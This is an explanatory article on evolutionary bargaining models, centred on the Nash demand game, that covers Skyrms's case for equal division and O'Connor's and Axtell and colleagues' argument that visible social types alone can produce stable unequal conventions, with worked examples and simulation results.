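# How bargaining between equal social groups produces unequal shares: the Nash demand game with social types

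## The Nash demand game between two social types

Suppose a man and a woman live together and both work full time. Any cooking, cleaning or childcare that one of them avoids falls to the other, so dividing the chores also divides their free time. Women tend to get the smaller share. LaCroix and O'Connor (2021), in *Power by Association*, cite research in which wives who earned as much as their husbands, or more, still tended to do more of the housework. Earnings alone do not explain this, and they suggest that part of the explanation lies outside the individual household, in society-wide patterns in which kind of person gets more.

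Economists and philosophers use a family of simple models to study whether one social group can gain and keep a larger share than another when neither began with more ability or power. Each model has two groups of people who differ only in some visible marker. Members repeatedly meet in pairs to divide something, and they adjust their demands based on experience. Applications include the division of housework, the split of a crop between landowner and sharecropper, and the prices that different kinds of customer pay for a car.

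### The game

The models are based on the Nash demand game, in which two players each demand a share of a resource without knowing the other's demand. If the demands total no more than the resource, each player gets what they demanded. If the demands total more, each player gets a fallback payoff, called the disagreement point, which may be zero.

John Nash developed the game in two papers. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who could both gain by cooperating, in more than one way. He assumed they were rational, fully informed about each other's tastes and "equal in bargaining skill", and assigned the value zero to the outcome in which they do not cooperate. From general principles he derived a single division, now known as the Nash bargaining solution, without modelling any offers or demands. He introduced the demand game in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash,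 1953), although later writers often date it to 1950. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe the demands in the 1953 game as take-it-or-leave-it, meaning that a player cannot revise a demand after seeing the other's. Nash also gave a longer version, in which the players first commit themselves to threats that determine what each receives if bargaining fails.

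When players can demand any amount, the game has infinitely many stable outcomes, including 50/50, 60/40 and 90/10 splits. Most evolutionary modellers therefore limit players to three demands. In the 3/5/7 game, the resource is worth 10 and a player can demand 3 (Low), 5 (Medium) or 7 (High). The 4/5/6 game works the same way. In the table below, the disagreement point is 0 for both players, and each cell lists Player 1's payoff first.

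| | Player 2: Low (3) | Player 2: Medium (5) | Player 2: High (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Low (3) | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | **3, 7** |
| Player 1: Medium (5) | 5, 3 | **5, 5** | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: High (7) | **7, 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The cells in bold are the game's three pure Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and "pure" means that each player makes one demand for certain instead of choosing by lottery. At Low/High, Player 1 gets 3 and Player 2 gets 7. If Player 1 demanded 5 or 7 instead, the total would rise to 12 or 14 and Player 1 would get nothing. Player 2 can only demand less, and would then get less. High/Low is the same outcome with the players swapped. At Medium/Medium, a player who switches to 7 gets nothing, and one who switches to 3 gets 3 instead of 5.

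All three pairs of demands are stable because they use up the resource exactly, whether or not the split is fair. In each of the other six cells, at least one player could do better by changing their demand. If both players ask for 3, they leave 4 units unclaimed, which either could have had by asking for 7. If both ask for 7, they get nothing, and either would have done better by asking for 3.

The disagreement point need not be zero or the same for both players. For the couple with the chores, it might be the life each would lead after a divorce. When the two points differ, D stands for the disagreement point of the better-placed player or group and d for that of the other. All three equilibria survive as long as both D and d are smaller than the Low demand. But if one player in the 3/5/7 game receives 4 whenever the demands are incompatible, that player does better against a High demand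 by demanding more than Low, which yields 4 instead of 3. The equilibrium in which this player takes the small share therefore disappears.

Power in these models means a higher disagreement point. People with a secure fallback lose less if bargaining fails, so they can risk asking for more. LaCroix and O'Connor present this as one of several aspects of power, since a powerful person might also take options away from an opponent or change what the opponent believes.

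### Types, conventions and inequity

A social type is a group that people recognise by a visible marker, or tag, that does not itself affect ability or payoffs. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, mention dark or light skin and brown or blue eyes. Their simulated individuals, or agents, are equally competent and follow the same rule of behaviour whichever tag they carry. Real categories such as gender, race and caste come with long histories and large material differences, which the modellers deliberately leave out. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, sees much of the value of the exercise in starting from groups that are otherwise identical.

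A marker can matter only if people respond to it. In the models, they respond through type-conditioned strategies, which set a demand for bargaining with each type. O'Connor writes such a strategy as a pair with the own-type demand first, so (Medium, Low) means asking for 5 from one's own type and 3 from the other. With three possible demands for each type, there are nine strategies, three of which, such as (Medium, Medium), ignore the marker.

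A population with two types has three bargaining relationships, one within each type and one between them. A convention is a stable pattern of demands in one of these relationships, where no individual gains by changing only their own demand. The 3/5/7 game allows three conventions between the types: both demand Medium, the first demands High and the second Low, or the reverse. The last two are unequal conventions.

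An unequal convention holds for the same reason that Low/High is an equilibrium between two players, except that each person now faces a whole group. If every member of type A demands 7 from every member of type B, a B who holds out for 5 gets nothing every time. Each B therefore does best to give in as long as the As demand 7, and the As have no reason to demand less while the Bs give in.

Axtell and colleagues call these patterns discriminatory norms. Cochran and O'Connor (2019), in *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions*, point out that people who follow a norm are usually understood to believe that they ought to, and the agents in these models have no such belief. The patterns are better called conventions in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, meaning stable ways of doing things that might have been otherwise and that each person prefers to follow given that the others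 do.

A population may also fail to reach any convention. In a fractious state, some members demand High and others Low, with no shared rule for which of two people who meet should demand which. If both demand High, they waste the whole resource, and if both demand Low, they leave part of it unclaimed.

Inequality is any difference in reward, while inequity is a mismatch between reward and contribution or claim. Cochran and O'Connor illustrate the difference with shared work. If one of two co-authors does more of the research and gets the more prestigious place in the author list, the result is unequal but equitable. If a diligent student and an idle one get the same grade for a joint project, the result is equal but inequitable. In the basic Nash demand game, nobody works for the resource and both players have the same claim to it, so any unequal division is also inequitable.

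### Two ways to learn

Nash's players choose their demands by reasoning, while agents in evolutionary models have less information and adjust their demands with experience. Modellers have to specify how the agents adjust, and two rules recur throughout the literature.

Replicator dynamics tracks the share of a population that uses each strategy. A strategy's share grows when its users earn more than the population average and shrinks when they earn less. Biologists can interpret this as natural selection. For human groups, the usual interpretation is that people copy those who are doing well.

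O'Connor's lecture slides, *Dynamics of Inequity*, give an example of the 4/5/6 game with a single population and a disagreement point of 0. At the start, 20% of the population demand Low, 50% demand Medium and 30% demand High, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

- A demand of 4 fits with any other demand, so Low earns 4 every time.
- A demand of 5 fits with Low and Medium, which make up 70% of encounters, so Medium earns 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 on average.
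- A demand of 6 fits only with Low, so High earns 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

The population average weights each payoff by the share of people who receive it: 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 2.91. Low and Medium earn more than this average, so they will spread and High will decline. In the simplest step-by-step form of the rule, a strategy's new share is its old share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the average payoff. Low goes from 20% to 27.5% (20 × 4 ÷ 2.91), Medium from 50% to 60.1%, and High from 30% to 12.4%.

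Low earned the most in that step, but High demands are now so rare that Medium earns 5 × 0.876 = 4.38, while Low still earns 4. From this point Medium grows faster than Low, High shrinks towards zero, and the population moves towards a state in which everybody demands half.

With two types, the same calculation applies to each type separately. In O'Connor's basic version, people copy only members of their own type, and an A's average payoff from a demand against Bs depends on the mix of demands among the Bs. If 20% of Bs demanded Low, 50% Medium and 30% High, an A would earn an average of 4 by demanding Low, 3.5 by demanding Medium and 1.2 by demanding High, whatever most other As demanded.

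The other rule, best reply to memory, models individual agents. Each agent remembers the demands of its last *m* opponents and makes whichever demand would have done best against them. If several demands tie, the agent picks among them at random. Axtell and colleagues add a small probability ε that the agent ignores its memory and makes a random demand, which can represent a mistake or an experiment.

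LaCroix and O'Connor work through an example of the 4/5/6 game with two players, a memory of four encounters and, again, a disagreement point of 0. Player 1 remembers one Medium demand and then three High ones. A demand of 4 would have succeeded every time and earned 16. A demand of 5 would have succeeded once and earned 5, and a demand of 6 would always have failed. Player 1 therefore demands Low. Player 2 remembers four Low demands. Demands of 4, 5 and 6 would have earned 16, 20 and 24, so Player 2 demands High.

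Both players then add this round to their memory and forget their oldest entry. Player 1 now remembers four High demands, and Player 2 still remembers four Low ones. Their best replies are the same as before, so they will play Low/High in every later round unless one of them makes an error.

When there are two types, each agent keeps a separate memory of its encounters with each type. An agent that has met three demanding members of the other type expects a fourth, whom it has never met, to be demanding too. This expectation may be wrong. Axtell and colleagues describe a population where most agents intend to demand Low, but one agent has by chance met only High demands and another only Medium ones. Both agents respond sensibly to their own experience, but that experience doesn't represent the population.

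The two rules can lead to different behavior even with identical information. An agent that remembered two Low, five Medium and three High demands, the same proportions as in the replicator example, would demand Low, since Low would have earned 40, compared with 35 for Medium and 12 for High. Under replicator dynamics, Medium spread in that step because it only had to beat the average. Replicator dynamics always leads from the same starting shares to the same end, whereas with memory the outcome can depend heavily on who happens to meet whom in the early rounds.

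### Where the process ends

The basin of attraction of a stable state is the set of starting states from which the process ends there. For instance, the mixture of 20% Low, 50% Medium and 30% High lies in the basin of the state in which everyone demands Medium.

A state is stochastically stable if the process spends almost all its time there in the very long run when agents make random errors very rarely. A state that is not stochastically stable can still last for an enormous number of rounds before errors dislodge it.

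Both ideas bear on what follows from a neutral start, in which neither type has an advantage in beliefs, habits, numbers or disagreement points. Researchers hold three views about how equal and unequal shares arise. The philosopher Brian Skyrms did much to establish the view that equal division evolves because people who repeatedly divide things mostly learn to ask for half. Axtell and colleagues and O'Connor are among those who argue that types alone can produce unequal division, since two groups that differ only in a marker can learn a convention that gives one of them more. A third view, which grew out of Nash's work and its later use in the economics of the family, is that unequal shares result from unequal power, so the side with the better disagreement point takes more.

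## The case that equal division evolves

Skyrms set out the argument in his 1996 book *Evolution of the Social Contract*. It concerns a single population whose members look alike, so when two of them meet, nothing about either person settles who should ask for more. Two of the three equilibria of the 3/5/7 game, Low/High and High/Low, require the players to make different demands, so two people with the same habit cannot reach them. Medium/Medium is the only equilibrium in which both players make the same demand, so a population of look-alikes can avoid all waste only if everybody demands half.

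A population in which everyone demands half is also hard to change, because a newcomer who demands anything else earns less than the people already there. Populations in which everyone demands Low, or everyone demands High, lack this protection. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a small group that tries something else does worse. Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, credit the economist Robert Sugden (1986) with the result that demanding half is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in this game.

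That would settle the matter if populations always ended up with one habit. They can also get stuck in a mixture.

### The fractious state

Suppose nobody in the 3/5/7 game demands Medium, and let *p* be the share of people who demand Low. Low is compatible with every demand, so people who demand it get 3 at every meeting. High is compatible only with Low, so people who demand it get 7*p* on average. The two demands do equally well when 7*p* = 3, which gives 3/7 Low (about 43%) and 4/7 High (about 57%). The population returns to this mixture after a small disturbance. If the share of Low rises above 3/7, High yields more than 3 and people switch to it. If the share falls below 3/7, High yields less than 3 and people switch to Low.

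Everyone in this fractious state averages 3 units, compared with 5 under equal division. In 16 of every 49 encounters, both people demand High and get nothing. In another 9 of every 49, both demand Low and leave 4 units unclaimed. On average, 4 of every 10 units are wasted.

Yet a person who starts asking for half does even worse. A demand for Medium succeeds against anyone who does not demand High, so its average payoff is 5 times the share of people who don't. That is more than the certain 3 from demanding Low only when fewer than 40% demand High. In the fractious state 57% do, so a person who switches to Medium alone averages only 5 × 3/7, or about 2.14, even though everyone would gain if enough people switched together.

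### How often equal division wins

The state a population reaches depends on where it starts. Alexander and Skyrms estimated the basins of attraction with a game in which two people divide ten dimes, each demanding a whole number of them. They drew 100,000 starting mixtures at random and ran replicator dynamics on each until it settled. The average payoffs in the table are calculated as above, since everyone in a fractious state averages the lower of its two demands.

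| Where the population settled | Average payoff | Runs out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 4 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 3 | 8,801 |
| Some demand 2, others 8 | 2 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | 1 | 38 |

Populations reach less wasteful states more often, which fits O'Connor's explanation that equal division attracts more populations because it is efficient. The size of the coins made little difference, with between 57% and 63% of random starting points leading to equal division whether people divided quarters, dimes or pennies. The figure is somewhat higher with only three possible demands. *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation* (Wagner 2012) reports 71.7% for demands of a third, a half and two thirds.

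These percentages treat every starting mixture as equally likely, and nobody knows what mixtures real populations started from. Even if that assumption is right, more than a quarter of populations get stuck without reaching equal division, and Alexander and Skyrms thought this fell short of an explanation. Rare random errors favour equal division in the very long run, but Alexander and Skyrms gave that little weight. For errors to move a population of 10,000 from the 4/6 state to equal division, 1,334 of the people who demand 6 would have to try 5 at the same moment.

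The pull toward equal division is more secure when the population is already close to it, because there it does not depend on replicator dynamics. Skyrms showed this for the game with thirds and halves in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*. Once more than 70% of people demand half, that demand yields an average of at least 0.35 of the resource. Demanding a third yields 0.33, and demanding two thirds yields at most 0.2. Any learning rule that makes the demand with the highest payoff more common will then move the population to equal division.

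### Meeting people like oneself

All these runs paired people at random. In his book Skyrms also considered populations in which people who make the same demand meet more often than they would by chance. If a share *x* of the population makes some demand, the chance that one of them meets another is *x* + *e*(1 − *x*), where *e* is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if they meet only people who make the same demand. With *e* = 0.2, even a person whose demand is very rare meets someone who shares it about one time in five.

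This favours Medium, because two Medium demanders earn more from each other than two Lows or two Highs do. In the 3/5/7 game with *e* = 0.2, High demanders meet each other more often, and the fractious mixture shifts to about 54% Low. A rare Medium demander then meets another Medium in 20% of encounters and a Low in about 43%, so it earns 5 × 0.63, or 3.14, on average. Everyone else still averages 3, so Medium spreads. Medium can invade the fractious mixture once *e* passes about 0.17. In Skyrms's own version, where the demands are one third, one half and two thirds, every starting mixture that contained some half-demanders evolved to equal division at *e* = 0.2. He called the result "perhaps, the beginning of an explanation" of our concept of justice.

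D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, asked why everybody should meet their own kind more often than chance. Skyrms had pointed out that populations do not scatter, so like tends to meet like. That is a fair reason if people inherit their demands, but he also meant the argument to cover people who learn or choose them, who have their own reasons to seek or avoid each other. Medium demanders gain by finding each other, Low demanders get 3 from anybody and have no reason to be choosy, and High demanders do better to avoid each other.

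To test this, D'Arms and colleagues simulated a finite population, forming pairs one at a time. With Skyrms's settings, they nearly reproduced his results. When they applied the 0.2 correlation to Medium demanders alone, the fractious state came back. By Skyrms's formula, this happens because High demanders no longer meet each other more often than chance, and a rare Medium demander in the 3/5/7 game earns only about 2.71. When they also let High demanders avoid one another to the same degree, the basin of the fractious state grew by about 67%. They then added a payoff penalty for searching for suitable partners, which Low demanders never have to do, and the basin grew by roughly another 13%. The penalty was arbitrary and the basin sizes are rough estimates, but each change they made for realism worked against equal division.

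Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, also suspected that free choice of partners would help the greedy, and they raised another difficulty. Skyrms assumed that each person always makes the same demand, but someone could instead toss a coin before each encounter to decide whether to ask for a third or two thirds. A population of coin-tossers is as wasteful as the fractious state but, like equal division, it is evolutionarily stable. So Sugden's result holds only among people who always make the same demand, and Barrett and colleagues could not say whether coin-tossing or equal division would be more robust.

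They also doubted that our ancestors often made simultaneous bids and lost everything if the bids were too high. D'Arms and colleagues were more lenient. Two people who have secured some food together and let it spoil while they argue are playing something close to the Nash demand game. But such people usually know each other and can pick their partners, so examples like this make the game more realistic and random meeting less so. Skyrms (1999), in *Reply to critics*, maintained that the game has general significance for social exchange. He rated it at least as important for a theory of the social contract as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of cooperation and betrayal.

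Skyrms conceded much of the criticism about who meets whom. In his paper on stability, he proved that with *e* = 0.2 his result survives any sufficiently small change to the model, including small changes in the pattern of meetings. D'Arms and colleagues made larger changes, and he accepted that arbitrary changes of this kind can restore the fractious state. He wrote that the explanation needs independent arguments for positive correlation, and that his models only "begin that story". He suspected that the fractious state would become unstable again if people were better at both seeking and avoiding their own kind. D'Arms and colleagues had found the opposite in their own runs, and neither side settled the question.

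### Bargaining with neighbours

A separate argument for equal division comes from a model in which people bargain only with their neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 simulated people on a 100 by 100 grid. In each generation, everyone bargained over ten dimes with each of their eight neighbours and added up the proceeds. Anyone with a more successful neighbour then copied the demand of the most successful one. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs from random starts, and in every exception fewer than 17 of the 10,000 people had started out demanding half. It took over in about 16 generations on average, while replicator dynamics took 46 to settle.

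This is due to the fixed neighbours, not the copying rule. When Alexander and Skyrms gave everyone eight new neighbours drawn at random in each generation, equal division won 6,833 of 10,000 runs, against 9,972 with fixed neighbours. Both figures were almost the same under a gentler rule, which let people copy any neighbour who did better than they had.

Whether a patch of people who demand half grows depends on its border. Someone in the patch one row back from the border has eight neighbours who also demand half, and earns 40. A person just across the border who demands 6 does best when all five neighbours on that side demand 4. That person earns 6 from each of them and nothing from the three neighbours in the patch, for a total of 30. The nearest person in the patch earns 35. People along the border therefore copy those who demand half, and the patch grows.

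A person who demands 9 among people who demand 1 briefly does better, earning 45, and all the neighbours copy that demand. But the people who demand 9 then mostly face each other and earn nothing, and those who demand half soon regain the places they lost and gain more.

People on the grid meet their own kind because they copy those who live nearby, not because they choose to. This answers the complaint that Skyrms put the correlation in by hand, but only for people who stay where they are. In the simulations of D'Arms and colleagues, being able to move away from other greedy people in search of modest ones helped the greedy. Someone on the grid who demands 6 cannot do this. Alexander and Skyrms thought that bargaining with neighbours might be closer to the early stages of human cultural evolution. If so, their result is better evidence about those stages than about a large town.

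### When people must cooperate first

Wagner found a way to favour equal division while keeping meetings random. In the usual game the resource simply appears, but Wagner had two people produce it first in a stag hunt. Each chooses between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and catching a hare alone. If both hunt stag, they play the Nash demand game over the meat. If only one does, that person gets nothing. Anyone who hunts hare gets a smaller but certain reward.

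The effect arises because everyone in the fractious state averages only the Low demand, which is 3 in the 3/5/7 game. If a hare is worth more than 3, people do better hunting alone, and the fractious population breaks down. Equal division pays 5, so it remains stable until a hare is worth more than half of what two people can produce together. With demands of a third, a half and two thirds, unequal division becomes unstable once a hare is worth more than a third of the joint product.

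Less valuable hares also favor equal division. Wagner set the joint product at 4, tried hares worth from 0.05 to 1.6, and ran the model from 50,000 random starting points for each value. At every value, populations that learned to cooperate reached equal division more often than the 71.7% Wagner had found for the bargaining game alone. This comparison excludes populations that gave up on stags, and a valuable hare gives players a reason never to cooperate. Over part of the range, though, cooperation was also more common than in an ordinary stag hunt.

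The hare differs from a disagreement point because people take it before bargaining starts rather than after bargaining fails. In Wagner's model, the hare is also worth the same to everyone.

### Whether a dislike of inequality pays

People in all these models pass on demands and do not care about fairness as such. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell instead had people pass on preferences, and asked whether a dislike of inequality could survive in competition with selfishness when natural selection or imitation rewards only material gain.

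Torsell's players divide 10 units. Each demands 2.5, 5 or 7.5, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. A selfish player values an outcome at the amount received. A fair-minded player subtracts a quarter of the gap between the two shares, so getting 2.5 while the partner gets 7.5 is worth 1.25 to them. Each player plays 50 rounds with one randomly chosen partner, without knowing the partner's type. Players start with random beliefs about what the partner will demand, revise them after every round, and make whichever demand looks best by their own preferences. Torsell ran 100,000 pairings for each combination of types. The table shows the average number of units the row player collected over 50 rounds, where an equal split every time would yield 250.

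| | Selfish partner | Fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish player | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded player | 236 | 234 |

Fair-minded players, who dislike inequality, collect more than selfish players whichever type of partner they get. One reason is that two fair-minded players settle into a stable pattern after about 3 rounds, while two selfish players need about 6 and waste resources in the meantime. The other is that fair-minded players are slower to accept a smaller share, so unequal splits more often favor them. A selfish player who expects the partner to demand either 5 or 7.5 gives in and asks for 2.5 once the chance of 7.5 exceeds 50%, but a fair-minded player holds out until it exceeds about 71%. When the two types met, they split equally in about 90% of runs, while the fair-minded player ended up with the larger share in 7.2% and the selfish player in 2.1%.

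Since the fair-minded do better against both types, they spread from any starting share under any rule that makes types with higher payoffs grow faster. Torsell also simulated 1,000 populations of 200 people, and the fair-minded took over in 990 of them, including 77 of the 87 that began with 20 or fewer fair-minded people. The same held in the 3/5/7 game. In the 4/5/6 game the advantage almost vanished, because two fair-minded players got 223 each and players in every other pairing got 222.

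Torsell does not conclude that people everywhere should dislike inequality, which would be hard to reconcile with evidence that attitudes to fairness vary between cultures. The populations contained only two kinds of preference, and a person's success depended on a single game. Fair-minded people who also had to play games where fairness is a disadvantage might well lose in those games what they gain by being stubborn in this one.

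## The case that social types alone produce unequal division

Equal division has an advantage among people who look alike because it is the only way for two people with the same habit to share a resource without waste. A visible marker removes that advantage. Suppose the population in the 3/5/7 game consists of two equally large types, A and B, and everyone can see each person's type. If every A demands 7 from Bs and every B demands 3 from As, the demands add up to 10 whenever an A meets a B, so nothing is wasted, just as when two people both demand 5.

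Two people who look alike could not follow such a rule. O'Connor calls tags a symmetry breaker because they put two people who would otherwise be in identical positions into different ones. The tag gives neither person a better claim, and any other visible marker would work as well. A rule that favours Bs works just as well as one that favours As, so nothing about the types determines which will come out ahead.

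The marker helps only when an A meets a B, since two As still look alike, as do two Bs. *Persistence of discrimination* (2017), which revisits the model of Axtell and colleagues, describes agents who respond to tags as playing two separate games, one with their own type and one with the other. Within each type, the argument for equal division still applies, and so does the risk of a fractious state.

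### What each demand earns against the other type

When the two types bargain with each other, payoffs work as they do in a single population, except that each type's payoffs depend only on the other type's demands. Let *L*, *M* and *H* be the shares of the other type who demand Low, Medium and High. With a disagreement point of 0, Low earns 3, Medium earns 5 × (1 − *H*) on average and High earns 7 × *L* on average. Comparing these payoffs in pairs gives the best replies.

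| Comparison | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Medium beats Low | 5 × (1 − *H*) > 3 | Fewer than 2/5 of the other type demand High |
| High beats Low | 7 × *L* > 3 | More than 3/7 of the other type demand Low |
| High beats Medium | 7 × *L* > 5 × (*L* + *M*) | Low demanders outnumber Medium demanders by more than 2.5 to 1 |

People who face mostly High demands do best to ask for Low, and the people they bargain with then do best to keep asking for High.

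In a single population, everyone bargains within the same group, so when High becomes more common, High demanders meet each other more often and earn less, which limits its spread. This limit is absent between types. Members of type A do not bargain with each other in this game, so an A who demands 7 from Bs loses nothing when other As start doing the same. The Bs lose instead, and they respond by asking for less.

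### Why the fractious state breaks down

Suppose the As and the Bs both start with the fractious mixture of a single population, 3/7 Low and 4/7 High, when they bargain with each other. Low and High again earn 3 each.

Suppose the share of As who demand High rises slightly, from 4/7 (about 57%) to 60%. A B who demands High then succeeds with only 40% of As and earns 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 on average, while Low still earns 3, so Low spreads among the Bs. Once more than 3/7 of Bs demand Low, High earns As more than 3 on average and spreads among them. This further lowers what Bs earn from High, and the process continues until every A demands High and every B demands Low.

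If the share demanding High had risen by the same amount in both types, both would have drifted back to the original mixture, as a single population does. Only differences between the types grow. Two finite groups whose members learn separately and sometimes make mistakes will almost never match exactly, so in practice the fractious state between them cannot last.

Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, describes the same feedback in the 4/5/6 game. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of the other demand 6, and everyone else demands 4. Demanding 6 then earns members of the first group 4.2 on average and members of the second group 2.4, while demanding 4 always earns 4. Demanding 6 therefore becomes more common in the first group and less common in the second. Bruner credits Skyrms and Zollman (2010) with showing that groups who bargain only with each other avoid wasteful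 mixtures of demands and end up either at equal division or at a convention in which one side takes more.

A theorem that Selten proved in 1980 explains why. As *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) recounts, when players occupy distinct roles, a strategy is evolutionarily stable only if it is part of a strict Nash equilibrium, in which anyone who changes strategy alone does worse. Equal division and both unequal conventions meet this standard. No mixture does, because the demands in a lasting mixture must all earn the same, so a person can swap one for another without losing anything. The theorem also rules out coin-tossing between types, which Barrett and colleagues had raised as an alternative to equal division in a single population. But it gives equal division no priority over the unequal conventions.

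### A worked example

Replicator dynamics makes the process easy to follow by hand. Suppose that 25% of As demand Low from Bs, 25% demand Medium and 50% demand High. Among Bs, 50% demand Low from As, 20% demand Medium and 30% demand High.

An A who demands Medium succeeds with the 70% of Bs who do not demand High and earns 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. An A who demands High succeeds with half of the Bs and earns 7 × 0.5 = 3.5. Bs earn 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 from demanding Medium and 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 from demanding High. Both types earn 3 from demanding Low. Weighted by the starting shares, the average payoff is 3.375 for As and 2.525 for Bs. Applying the replicator rule to each type separately then gives the shares in the next round.

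| Demand | As: start | As: payoff | As: next round | Bs: start | Bs: payoff | Bs: next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 3 | 22.2% | 50% | 3 | 59.4% |
| Medium | 25% | 3.5 | 25.9% | 20% | 2.5 | 19.8% |
| High | 50% | 3.5 | 51.9% | 30% | 1.75 | 20.8% |

Medium and High earned the As the same amount in this round, but now that 59.4% of Bs demand Low, High earns an A about 4.16 and Medium about 3.96. Low is still the best demand for the Bs, by a wider margin than before. Further rounds move the As toward High and the Bs toward Low. After five rounds, 74% of As demand High and 93% of Bs demand Low, and the process ends with all As demanding 7 and all Bs demanding 3.

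The As started out more demanding, but that alone did not produce the unequal outcome. Suppose the same people, in equal numbers of each type, had no markers and made the same demands of everyone they met. The population would be 37.5% Low, 22.5% Medium and 40% High. Low and Medium would both earn 3 and High only 2.625, so High would become less common. Medium would then earn the most, and the population would end at equal division. The same initial demands therefore lead to unequal division only when people can tell the types apart.

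### Dark and light agents

The worked example started from unequal shares that were chosen in advance. Axtell and colleagues showed how such differences can develop from individual agents' experience. They simulated 100 agents, 50 with a dark tag and 50 with a light one, who played the 3/5/7 game with the pie measured as 100%. In each period, 50 randomly drawn pairs bargained, so an agent bargained once per period on average, and about half of its partners were of the other type.

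Every agent played the best reply to its memory, which had a length of 20, except that with probability 0.2 it chose a demand at random. A random choice is the best reply one time in three, so only about 13% of demands were errors.

Axtell and colleagues show four runs, each from a different random starting state.

| Periods elapsed | Among dark agents | Among light agents | Between dark and light |
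|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Close to equal division | Close to equal division | Close to equal division |
| 150 | Close to equal division | Fractious | Close to equal division |
| 225 | Close to equal division | Close to equal division | Dark agents demand High, light agents Low |
| 260 | Close to equal division | Fractious | Dark agents demand High, light agents Low |

In the run that lasted 225 periods, agents treated their own type fairly, but when a dark agent met a light one, the dark agent took 70% of the pie and left 30%. Light agents had come to expect dark agents to be demanding, and dark agents had come to expect light agents to give in. Each side's behaviour kept confirming the other's expectations.

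When both sides follow the convention, they get payoffs of 70 and 30. If about 13% of demands on each side are errors, the average payoffs fall to about 58 and 27, because a mistaken demand often leaves both agents with nothing. Dark agents still get more than twice as much as the other side.

In the run that Axtell and colleagues found most interesting, which lasted 260 periods, the dark agents again took 70 from the light agents, while the light agents failed to agree on a norm among themselves. Axtell and colleagues call this "a divided underclass oppressed by a unified elite". In the single-type simulations, a population without a norm averaged only about a quarter of the pie per person, so a light agent in this run would get roughly as little from its own type as from the dark agents. Every agent was making its best reply to its own experience, yet the result was unequal and wasteful.

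In the model, the elite does not prosper because the underclass is divided, though the phrase may suggest this. Agents use a separate memory for each type when choosing their demands, so what light agents learn from each other does not affect what they demand of dark agents. The run in which light agents were fractious among themselves but shared equally with dark agents illustrates this. A harmonious group can also get an unfair share from outsiders.

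The four runs show which patterns can arise but not how often each does. O'Connor notes that the two types in this model most often reach equal division.

### Why the disadvantaged keep demanding Low

People who get the smaller share under an unequal convention may know that it is unfair, but each would get even less by being the only one to refuse it. Consider a light agent in the third run, who remembers 20 encounters with dark agents. Allowing for errors, the memory might contain 17 High demands, two Medium ones and one Low one. Against those opponents, always demanding Low (3) would have earned 60 units, Medium (5) would have earned 15, and High (7) would have earned 7. Medium becomes a better demand than Low only when at most 7 of the 20 remembered opponents demanded High, which would take at least 13 mistakes by dark agents. With an error rate of 0.2, that many mistakes are very unlikely.

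Generosity by a single member of the favoured type would not help either. If one dark agent asked for 5 instead of 7, light agents would still ask for 3 and get 3, and the remaining 2 units would go to waste.

Bs could bring about equal division by acting together. Suppose all the Bs have been demanding Low and some of them switch to Medium. Once fewer than 5/7 of Bs demand Low, As do better to demand Medium (5) than High (7). So if more than 2/7 of Bs, or about 29%, demanded Medium for long enough, As who learn from experience would start to demand Medium too. Once fewer than 2/5 of As demanded High, Medium would be the best reply for Bs as well, and both groups would settle on equal division.

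Change is hard to start because every B who holds out gives up a guaranteed 3 units at each meeting with an A who demands High, and every B would prefer that others held out instead. O'Connor connects this to the work of the philosophers Ann Cudd and Susan Moller Okin, who emphasise that oppressed women often cooperate with their own oppression because it is the rational choice for each of them. O'Connor concludes that moral education or anti-bias training may achieve little by itself, since people have to make different demands before others learn to respond differently. On this view, protest works partly by getting enough people to change their demands at once, which is easier when members of a disadvantaged group have places to meet and coordinate.

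### O'Connor's general claim

In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), O'Connor uses models of this kind to argue more broadly that unfair conventions are so common across societies because they need so little to get started. In a 2021 UCI interview about the book, also titled *The Origins of Unfairness*, she says that such conventions easily emerge even without gender or racial bias, although she accepts that bias plays an important part in real inequity.

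She identifies three preconditions: people must recognise social categories, adjust their behaviour to the category of the person they face, and learn to do what benefits them. She thinks all three are present in most societies and hard to remove, though it is debatable whether real categories and real learning fit this description.

When people cannot condition their behaviour on the other player's category, two groups can still settle into different roles, but only if they interact enough with each other. *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games* (Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2016) analyses two groups whose members act the same way towards everyone. In the hawk-dove game, a player either fights for a resource (hawk) or yields it (dove), and each is the better reply to the other. The payoffs in the paper's example would lead a single population to settle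 at two-thirds hawks. When fewer than half of a player's interactions were with the other group, both groups settled at that same mixture. When the share was between half and two-thirds, one group became all hawks and the other remained mixed. Above two-thirds, one group became all hawks and the other all doves.

In the model of Axtell and colleagues, about half of all meetings are between types, which in this analysis is the borderline for opposite roles to emerge without conditioning. Conditioning removes this constraint, because an agent that sets a separate demand for the other type adjusts it only to how that type behaves, however often the agent meets its own type. Groups that deal almost entirely with each other, as employers and workers do when they bargain over wages, could fall into opposite roles even without conditioning.

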